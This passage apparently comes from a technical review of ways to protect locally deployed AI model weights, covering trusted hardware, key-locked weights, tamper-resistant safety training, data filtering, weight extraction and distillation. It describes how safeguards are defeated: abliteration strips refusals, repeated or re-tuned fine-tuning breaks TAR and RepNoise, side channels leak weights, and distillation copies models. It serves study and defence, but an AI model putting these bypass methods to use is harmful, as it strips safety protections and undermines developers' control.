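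Zheng and colleagues report that stolen copies did no better than random guessing. They also claim 16% less overhead than comparable schemes, but this figure may be provisional because the abstract still has a note beside it to insert the real value. The method relies on the structure of convolutional layers, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

Other researchers are still proposing replacements. In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues describe a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and a new way of masking language models, which they say increases running time by about half. In *SLIM*, a 2026 conference paper, Wang, Guan and colleagues still judged that no existing scheme was both secure and fast. The attacks on the earlier schemes were real, though designers of new schemes have an interest in finding fault with old ones.

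### If the TEE fails

All these results rest on the assumption that nobody can see inside the TEE. Zheng and colleagues call it "perfectly secure" in their experiments. Mao and colleagues exclude the TEE from the attacker's reach, but acknowledge that side channels (physical traces of a computation, such as its timing) remain a critical concern and suggest combining Amulet with other defences. Researchers have broken several server TEEs, so that assumption is a large one when the attacker owns the machine.

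Splitting the model can make such a break more useful. The owner already has the scrambled weights on her disk and only needs the scales, the order and any other masks, which are much smaller than the model. Amulet also decrypts the original weights inside the TEE before it scrambles them, so an attacker who could read the TEE at that moment wouldn't need to unscramble anything.

The speed measurements are also limited, because Zhang, Wang and Mao all used PCs with Intel's discontinued consumer version of SGX. The methods should work with other TEEs, but these timings don't show how fast they would be on a phone. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues instead try to protect whole language models with TrustZone, the TEE in Arm-based phones. They also have to choose between saving memory and running quickly.

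### Open to download, but not free to use

Scrambling stops users from copying the model but doesn't limit what they ask it. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets the more ambitious goal of a model that anyone can download and run, but that gives good answers only when the owner has authorised that particular input. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where "loyal" means the model enforces its owner's rules. Several of the researchers work at the Sentient Foundation, which promotes the idea.

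The user first sends the owner *h*(*x*), a value calculated from her input *x*. In a typical design, this value would identify the input without revealing it. If the owner approves, he uses a secret key *k* to produce a permission, *p*ₓ = σ(*h*(*x*), *k*), that works only for that input. She then runs the protected model on *x* and *p*ₓ. The model's answer must be within a small distance of the original model's if the permission is valid, and further away if it is not. The protection must also add only a limited amount of computation.

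Cheng and colleagues define security with two games. In both, the attacker can inspect and alter every part of the protected model and can obtain a set number of genuine permissions. The attacker wins the first game by building a copy that answers a new input well without permission, and the second by forging a permission for a new input. A scheme is secure if the attacker rarely wins either game within a reasonable time.

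An attacker can immediately defeat a simple licence check by deleting it. The check therefore has to be mixed into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would ruin the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible in principle if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model, but that method is far too slow to use.

They also prove that no scheme can survive unlimited authorised queries by an attacker with unlimited computing power, since the answers themselves eventually reveal how to imitate the model. For a simplified kind of learning, the number of answers an owner can safely authorise is at most proportional to

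(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where *d* measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the attacker will accept and δ is the chance that his copy misses that target. The theorem leaves the constant of proportion unspecified, so an owner can't use it to set an actual quota.

They consider five ways to build such a model:

| Method | What the user's machine needs | Contact with the owner | Main weakness |
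|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated check | Ordinary hardware | Permission for each input | A skilled user may remove it |
| TEE | A TEE that can run the model | Attestation at the start, then permission for each input | Relies on the chip maker and the TEE |
| Homomorphic encryption | Far more computing power | Owner decrypts each answer | Typically 1,000 to 100,000 times more computation |
| Hybrid | A TEE or encryption for a small core | Permission for each input | Only obfuscation protects the rest |
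| OML 1.0 | Ordinary hardware | A report of each use | Detects misuse only afterwards |

Cheng and colleagues ruled out TEEs for models with billions of parameters because they considered protected GPUs commercially unavailable. Nvidia now sells such GPUs for data centres, but that doesn't help someone with a phone or an ordinary PC. Homomorphic encryption needs no special chip, but in its basic form the owner can read every answer he decrypts, which defeats one of the main reasons for running a model locally.

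Only OML 1.0 includes experiments on a language model. It relies on fingerprints, which are secret questions with known answers that help the owner recognise the model in someone else's service. It doesn't stop an unauthorised user from running the model, so it falls short of the original goal.

### When local deployment becomes a cloud service

If each input needs its own permission, every answer requires the owner's server. The user can't get permissions in advance for questions she hasn't thought of yet, so the model stops being useful when the connection fails. The owner can charge for each use, refuse a customer or retire the product, as with a cloud service. Unlike with a cloud service, the user's text can stay on her machine, and she pays for the computing. This arrangement may suit a hospital with a reliable connection, but not a car in a tunnel or an air-gapped government office.

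A product that contacts the server only when the customer installs it, or once a month, is still local in practice. It keeps working between contacts, but the owner has less control during that time.

Keeping some of the model's layers on the server brings the product closer still to a cloud service. A language model needs all its layers for every token, so the user's machine would have to contact the server for each one. If a round trip took 50 milliseconds, the network would add 15 seconds to a 300-token answer. The server would also receive numbers calculated from the user's input, and might reconstruct much of the input from them.

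The developer would also have to decide how much of the model to withhold. The attacker in Zhang's study could train a replacement for a hidden layer whether it was in a TEE or on a server. When DarkneTZ hid only the last layer of ResNet18, the attacker's copy of the model was still right 70% of the time. A server could count the attacker's queries, but the attack needed few of them.

In the same tests, the protected side usually had to do most of the computation before the exposed layers stopped being useful to the attacker. If the protected side is a server, it would then be running most of the model. The tests used image classifiers related to publicly available models, so a developer whose model has no public relative might be able to leave more of it on the user's machine.

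## Locks trained into the weights

Encryption, trusted hardware and split models all try to keep the weights away from the user. If they fail and she gets the complete file, checks in the surrounding software no longer restrict her either, so any remaining restriction has to come from the weights themselves.

Researchers have tried to build three kinds of restriction into weights. Some models work well only for a user with a secret key. Others give normal answers but are slow to run or hard to fine-tune. The most ambitious are meant to refuse dangerous requests, or to lack the knowledge to answer them, even after someone has modified them. Many of the tests used open-weight models, but the results apply equally to a shipped model once someone has extracted its weights.

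### Models that need a key

*Deep-Lock* (2020) describes a lock for developers who sell licences to their models. The lock derives a series of keys from one secret and uses them to scramble every parameter. A thief who knows the architecture and all the scrambled values, but not the secret, gets wrong answers from the model. Like ordinary file encryption, this may stop an outsider who steals the file, but it does little against a licensed customer, whose machine has to unscramble the weights.

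In the same year, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a design in which no unscrambled weights exist. They put the key in the chip and trained the network with the key applied. The key assigns a 0 or a 1 to each neuron, a unit that adds up its weighted inputs. Where the key has a 1, the chip reverses the sign of the total. On a chip without the key, a total that should be 3 comes out as −3, and if the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the signal disappears. On small image classifiers, a wrong key cut accuracy by 70% to 80%. But a thief with a small part of the training data could fine-tune the stolen weights until they worked well without the key.

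*LoREnc*, published in May 2026 by a team based mainly at Samsung, removes part of each layer instead of scrambling it. Any matrix of weights, *W*, is a sum of simple patterns that can be ranked by size. LoREnc takes out the largest few, which together form a matrix *L*, and ships only the rest. It adds *L* to the adapter that a customer needs for a particular task, *F*. It then splits the sum into a part that goes on the disk, *S*, and a smaller part that serves as the key, *K*:

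(*W* − *L*) + *S* + *K* = *W* + *F*

A customer needs the key to get the exact model she paid for, because without it the model produces nonsense. With the four largest patterns missing from each protected layer, GPT-2 kept repeating the word "a" and a quotation mark. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.267 to 0.118 on a standard score of how well pictures match their descriptions. The lock added less than 1% to the computation.

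The researchers then tried to repair the damaged image generator by fine-tuning it. One pass through 100,000 training images raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images completely undid an older lock called NNSplitter. Removing 64 patterns instead of four limited the recovered score to 0.187 but made the model 28% slower on a phone. An attacker could train for more than one pass, but the researchers didn't test this.

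LoREnc also responds to Spectral DeTuning, an attack that Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen published in 2024. The attack applies when a developer keeps its base model private but releases several fine-tuned versions of it. Each version is the base plus a different small change, so an attacker who compares enough of them can estimate the base. This is a problem if the base lacks restrictions that the developer added later, or if the developer wants to sell the base separately.

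With LoREnc, the files on the customer's disk no longer add up to the true base plus a small change, because *L* is missing from the base and the stored adapters are incomplete. When the researchers ran Spectral DeTuning on a protected model, the weights it recovered were far from the originals, even when the attacker had many adapters. Two simpler ways of choosing the key did not withstand the same attack.

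However, *LoREnc* assumes that the keys are safe in a TEE and excludes key leaks and physical attacks from its claims. Someone who extracts one key can rebuild the corresponding fine-tuned model, as the equation shows. With the keys to several adapters, they could rebuild the multiple fine-tuned models that Spectral DeTuning needs.

### Models that are slow or hard to train

A developer may be willing to let people run a model but not adapt it to other uses. *SOPHON* (2024) describes non-fine-tunable learning, which trains a model before release to keep its original abilities but respond badly to fine-tuning for certain restricted tasks. In its tests, adapting a protected model to a restricted task took about as much effort as training a new model from scratch, or more. The tests covered seven tasks, six architectures, three fine-tuning methods and five optimisers (the algorithms that adjust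 the weights).

If this worked for a large language model, it would remove most of the benefit of stealing one for such a task. But the tests used fairly small models that classify or generate images, which are cheap to train from scratch anyway. The developer also has to choose the restricted tasks in advance, and there is no guarantee that the method will restrict any others.

In *Taylor Unswift* (2024), the developer publishes a language model with some of its weights replaced by the terms of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a function more closely as it gets longer. The model still gives almost the same answers. Mistral-7B averaged 0.460 on four tests after the change, compared with 0.461 originally. Fine-tuning it in this form failed and left the average at 0.078.

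Computing the series also slows the model down, which the paper presents as an advantage because it could prevent large-scale unauthorised use. The delay would affect a spammer who needs a million messages, but someone who wants one dangerous answer can wait. Faster hardware shortens the delay for everyone, and users can also train a fast model on the slow model's answers.

### How long ordinary refusals last

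Developers of chat models normally train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, malware and similar things. This works fairly well in a cloud service, where the user can only send text. A user who has the weights can suppress refusals by editing a single direction in them, a technique called abliteration.

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how easy it had become to remove a model's restrictions. According to a summary by the news site The Insider, journalists used a free tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

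The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that these had been downloaded over 13 million times. He also said he had removed the restrictions from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and download counts are weak evidence of how many people use the models or for what. But they show that removing refusals is a class break, because ordinary users can download a model that somebody else has already altered.

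*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that open-weight developers were comprehensively evaluating what their models could do once somebody removed the safeguards. A shipped model's refusals depend on whatever protects its weights, because an attacker who has spent months extracting the model could probably remove ordinary refusals within hours.

### Training against a simulated attacker

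A developer could try to train a model whose safeguards survive this kind of tampering. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied it to Meta's Llama 3 8B in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), mainly to keep the model from recovering knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They first suppressed this knowledge with a simpler method, then trained the model to resist attempts to restore it.

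TAR consists of one training process inside another. The inner loop imitates an attacker. It takes a copy of the current weights, θ₀ = θ, and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text:

θⱼ₊₁ = θⱼ − α∇*A*(θⱼ)

*A* measures how badly the model predicts the hazardous text. Its slope, ∇*A*, shows how a small change to each weight would affect *A*. The number α sets the size of each step. After 64 steps, the copy is the attacked model, attack(θ).

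The outer loop changes the starting weights so that this attack turns out badly for the attacker. It looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · average of *T*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · *R*(θ)

*T*, which is averaged over several simulated attacks, is low if the model is still useless for the hazardous purpose after an attack. *R* is low if the model, before any attack, still predicts ordinary text well and processes it internally much as the original did. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Without *R*, the training could succeed by ruining the model, because a model that outputs only random noise can't provide weapons knowledge.

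Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take a lot of computation, so TAR approximates it by measuring the slope of *T* at the attacked weights and applying that slope to the starting weights. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0 and the simulated attack moves it to 0.4. If the slope of *T* at 0.4 is −2, raising the weight would make the attack less successful. Ignoring *R*, an outer loop with a step size of 0.1 changes the starting weight to 1.0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2. It then simulates new attacks from the new starting point. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times.

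The choice of *T* made a large difference. The first version was meant to make the attacked model predict hazardous text as badly as possible. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. It worked better to make the attacked model spread its probabilities evenly over all possible next tokens, which eventually disrupted every step of the simulated attack.

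Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most lasting 500 steps. They measured weapons knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on related but less dangerous topics, on which guessing scores 25%. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad test, leaving out the subjects related to each weapon type.

| Subject | Weapons knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge with TAR |
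|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Earlier methods protected far less well against the same attacks. With the best of them, the model still scored 61.3% on the biology questions afterwards. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about a tenth or more. The averages also overstate its protection, because an attacker can try several kinds of fine-tuning and keep the model that works best. Some attacks that trained only a small adapter succeeded against TAR.

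TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with the ordinary Llama model, a difference probably too small for a developer to rely on.

### Changing the attack

Four months after the TAR paper first appeared, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested the method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They also tested RepNoise, which is meant to make a model's internal activity on harmful text look like random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the two methods were claimed to resist, with small changes to the details.

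Repeating an attack was enough to break both defences, TAR and RepNoise. Fine-tuning normally involves some chance, such as the order in which the program reads the examples, so Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random orders. For each of three attacks on TAR, the best run raised the biology score above 60%, close to the score of the undefended model. Some attacks on RepNoise made the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. The original RepNoise test was run with shuffling of the examples switched off, so it measured only one possible outcome.

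Attacks also became more reliable when attackers used a popular training program instead of the one that came with each defence. TAR had worked partly by making the first few training steps so large that they damaged the model, and starting with smaller steps avoided this. Training on harmless biology text also restored much of the missing knowledge, so an attacker might not need hazardous material.

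In one version of TAR, some of the knowledge remained. The model scored about 25% when researchers asked the test questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when they asked the same questions in Llama's normal chat format. The TAR team later released a version without this weakness, but it often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Qi and colleagues also found damage that the original tests had missed. The corrected model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also answered more harmful requests of other kinds, with the share rising from 4.3% to 18.8% on one set. A customer would probably not pay for a model in this condition, even if the lock worked well.

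The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the revised version claims only hundreds. Qi and colleagues suggest describing such results the way safe makers describe their safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

### Attackers who train for longer, or not at all

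Researchers have proposed many more defences since TAR. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 and tested six, which did not include TAR or RepNoise. They applied each of the six to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three different step sizes, for 72 runs in total. Each run went through the examples three times and took 3,375 steps.

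In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, with harmfulness rising by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 with the largest step size, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and an undefended model reached 0.528.

Zloczower and colleagues think the problem lies in how researchers build these defences. Each one prepares a model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated fine-tuning run. An attacker can then train the finished model for longer. The developer can simulate a longer attack, but must eventually stop and release the model.

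Some results favored defenders. A method called VAA kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout, although it reduced the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. In other runs, the attack damaged the model. Alibaba's Qwen3 with VAA, for example, lost nearly half its general ability while becoming more harmful, so the attacker would have been left with a poor tool. Zloczower and colleagues ran each test only once, so individual results are somewhat uncertain.

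*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer method, BECON, and its results show how uncertain these defences are. In three runs of one test, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON's were all between 24.57 and 27.47. RepNoise did better in the first run. However, an attacker can repeat the fine-tuning until it succeeds, so the highest score matters most, and BECON's was much lower. This is progress, though three runs can't show how BECON would do against a determined attacker.

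An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM makes a model lose its general abilities when someone trains it to be harmful. Abliteration involves no training, so it doesn't trigger this loss. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration raised the share that the SEAM model answered from 2% to 73%. The share rose from 5% to 26% for the TAR model and from 13% to 85% for an ordinary Llama 3.1.

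These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, which makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would be. But ten variants, chosen beforehand using other questions, worked almost as well against SEAM. Kuo and colleagues also propose a repair that includes abliteration in the safety training, but it reduced the success of such attacks by only 10% to 20%.

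*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes. The customer in restricted local deployment is in this position unless the inference software and hardware stop her from reaching the model's internals.

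### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests but leaves its knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from acquiring the knowledge at all. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch.

Reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would be slow, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in without further checks. The researchers then used a small language model to choose which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, they skipped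 the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biological threats. They did no better than chance when the questions didn't show the possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the filtered-out material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of similar biology text. The models substantially resisted even 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on hazardous topics.

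This is the strongest result so far for a lock in the weights. The lock is harder to break because an attacker has to find suitable text and teach the model the missing knowledge, whereas she can undo training that only hides it. Even so, the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs. A commercial rival could afford to train for a hundred times as long, and nobody has shown that the models would resist that.

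An attacker can also give the model the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information could read it without a model's help. A filtered model may therefore still be a useful obstacle to people who don't know what to look for, but it is less of an obstacle to an expert, who can choose the right papers and use the model to work through them.

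The researchers also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had another model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added these papers to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

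A developer has to filter the data before training, so filtering can't protect a model that already exists. It suits specialised knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. The ability to write a convincing fraudulent e-mail would be much harder to filter out, because a model can learn it from ordinary correspondence. The experiments also used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous ability, and the models were far weaker than those that companies now sell. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in its training data.

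For a developer that ships its models, filtering has an advantage over a licence check or an encrypted file because it still works after an attacker has copied the weights. It also lets a developer control who can use the filtered-out material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run a filtered model in the cloud and give only trusted users access to a database of that material. With a local version, the developer could similarly supply the database only to a vetted laboratory. The laboratory could copy the documents, but other customers would have a model that was never trained on them.

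## Copying or replacing a model without opening it

A rival can try to get a protected model's abilities without breaking the protection. It can calculate some of the weights from the model's outputs, measure the signals a chip gives off while running the model, or train its own model on the outputs. It can also wait for someone to publish an equally good model.

### Calculating weights from outputs

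Before a language model chooses a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers called the hidden state, *g*. The final layer is a matrix *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It turns the hidden state into a list of scores, *z*, which the model then converts into probabilities:

*z* = *Wg*

A model produces far more scores than there are numbers in its hidden state. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, score 32,000 tokens from hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to work out *h*, and then most of the information in *W*, from the outputs alone.

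Suppose a tiny model has three tokens, a hidden state of two numbers and a final layer with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state (1, 2) gives the scores (1, 2, 3), and (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4). A third hidden state, (2, −1), gives (2, −1, 1), which is the second list of scores minus the first. Every list an outsider gets back will be a linear combination of the first two, however many prompts she sends. She can therefore conclude from the scores alone that the hidden state has two numbers.

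With a real model, the attacker sends *n* prompts and puts the lists of scores side by side in a matrix *Q*. If *H* is the matrix of the corresponding hidden states, then

*Q* = *WH*, so rank(*Q*) ≤ *h*

The rank is the largest number of columns you can pick without any being a combination of the others. It grows with each new prompt until it reaches *h*, then stops. Computers round numbers, so real outputs never fit this rule exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a standard method that sorts the independent patterns in a matrix by size, and looked for a sudden drop in size. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

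The same calculation gives the final layer as *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. The attacker can't remove *G*, because different combinations of final layer and hidden states produce identical outputs.

Commercial services don't display every score, but OpenAI's let users see the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore raise a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had covered the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models.

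| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the final layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

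A developer can't rely on the same fix for a local copy. The user's machine calculates all the scores, so unless that happens inside protected hardware, someone who can inspect its memory can read them directly. However, the final layer is of little use by itself, and it makes up only about 0.4% of the weights in the largest LLaMA model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the method to detect a narrow layer hidden just before the final one, but it still recovers only the final layer's weights.

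Researchers have recovered whole networks from their outputs, but only small ones that use the ReLU function between their layers. Carlini and colleagues give three layers of 100 neurons as an example of the size. As the input changes, a ReLU network's output follows straight lines that bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can find these bends by making very small changes to the input, then use them to calculate the weights.

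These attacks don't work on a large language model. An attacker can't make very small changes to its input, because the input is a series of whole tokens. Most large language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so there are no sharp bends to find, and they contain other components that the attacks can't handle. They are also at least thousands of times larger, and services round off the models' outputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get even one layer further.

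### Listening to the chip

A chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it is processing. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these signals to recover weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, which manufacturers build into products such as cameras and drones.

The attack relies on the fact that a chip can't add up hundreds of weighted inputs at once. It keeps a running total, *s*, and adds one or a few products at a time:

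*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

An attacker who knows the previous total and the input *x*ⱼ can predict the next total for each guess at the weight *w*ⱼ. Suppose the total is 10, the input is 2 and the attacker is choosing between weights of 3 and 4. A weight of 3 would change the total to 16, which flips three binary digits (01010 to 10000). A weight of 4 would change it to 18, which flips only two (01010 to 10010). More flips produce a stronger signal. One measurement is far too noisy to show the difference, but over millions of measurements with different inputs, the correct guess predicts the signal better than the others. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

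Horvath and colleagues replaced each computer's heat sink with a fan and placed a probe between small components near the chip. An oscilloscope recorded the signal 10 billion times a second. They knew the model's architecture and practised on a device of the same type with weights they had chosen. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, plus another day or two to line up the recordings. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports about 15 million recordings for the Jetson Nano.

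After that, each weight took five or six minutes to calculate. The researchers demonstrated this only on small groups of weights from the first two layers of an image classifier. At six minutes per weight, a model with 5 million weights would take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand, since the work is easy to divide. A language model with 3 billion weights, about the size of Apple's original on-device model, would take a thousand machines decades. A faster method could change this, but for now the attack threatens small, specialised models more than large ones.

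Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered the architecture of models, but not their weights, from Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running models on small devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board containing the chip, then used a motorised table to move a probe over the chip until they found the spot with the strongest signal. For each layer of the unknown model, they ran possible versions on the same kind of board and kept the one whose signal matched best. This gave them each layer's type, size and other settings with 99.91% accuracy, on networks as deep as ResNet-50.

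An attacker must know a model's architecture to use BarraCUDA, and TPUXtract can recover it, so the two attacks would be useful together. But they work on different chips, and neither team carried out a complete theft.

Owning the device makes every stage of the attack easier, because the owner can open it, choose the inputs, leave it running for ten days and buy a second one to practise on. An attacker would have to get past guards to reach a device in a data centre. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues make the same point in *Leaking at the Edge* about the Edge TPU, from which they recovered a model's inputs instead of its design. Nvidia acknowledged the findings of Horvath and colleagues and advised users to prevent physical access, which doesn't help when the user is the attacker. Encrypting the memory doesn't solve the problem either, because the chip still has to calculate with the unencrypted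 weights. A strict limit on the number of runs might solve it, since the attack needs millions of them, but only if the owner can't reset the counter.

### Training on the answers

A rival can distill a model without a laboratory by training its own model on the original's answers. The copy only approximates the original, and the rival needs a reasonably good model to start from and the computing power to train it, but it doesn't need to know anything about how the original works or where its weights are.

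A cloud service can watch for attempts to train a copy on its model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the warning signs as a huge volume of repetitive requests, spread over many accounts but aimed at the same few abilities. The company can then block the accounts or change the model's answers to make them less useful for training.

With a local copy, the developer normally sees none of this. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to the three campaigns it described, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A local server answering ten questions a second could produce that many exchanges in less than three weeks, without any accounts. Unless the inference software hides them, whoever runs the copy can also record the probabilities of all the candidate tokens, which teach the new model more than the text alone.

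A quota would have to be very low to stop a small distillation project. According to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An office of 50 people who each ask 20 questions a day would receive that many answers in a five-day week.

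Developers of reasoning models particularly want to protect the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because it makes good training material. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in an internal test, attempts to recover this hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. On a user's own machine, the reasoning passes through memory like all other data, and an air-gapped customer might not install the newer safeguards for months.

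Filters on the answers don't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI warns that a model trained on harmless answers about programming and cyber defence may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. The new model may not inherit the original model's refusals.

### The accusations of 2026

Most public information about large-scale distillation comes from companies that say they are its victims. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models. It said it had identified them with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. According to Anthropic, some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within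 24 hours.

In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) puts the total at more than 23 million for Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days. According to Anthropic, both companies secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. These questions are harder to spot because they come from real customers and don't look like a distillation campaign.

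US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). OpenAI then said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core group to Moonshot.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). According to Mediafax, when American officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials replied that distillation was an ordinary technique and that they were willing to act on proven theft. Chinese industry sources also attributed their companies' progress to better algorithms and architectures. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September, China was warning of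 countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

No independent party has published server logs or training data that would settle the dispute. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to be credible, but the company also used it to argue for restrictions on chip exports, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model. The claim that new safeguards have cut the amount of data taken by 90% to 99% is also Anthropic's own early estimate. If it is roughly right, a developer that ships a copy it can't monitor gives up a strong defense against this kind of copying.

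### When an open model catches up

Users have no need to break the restrictions on a model if an equally good one is free to download. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models. They used the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

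The estimated lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Edwards and Emberson expect their method to understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and because companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The true lag for general ability may therefore be closer to eight months than four.

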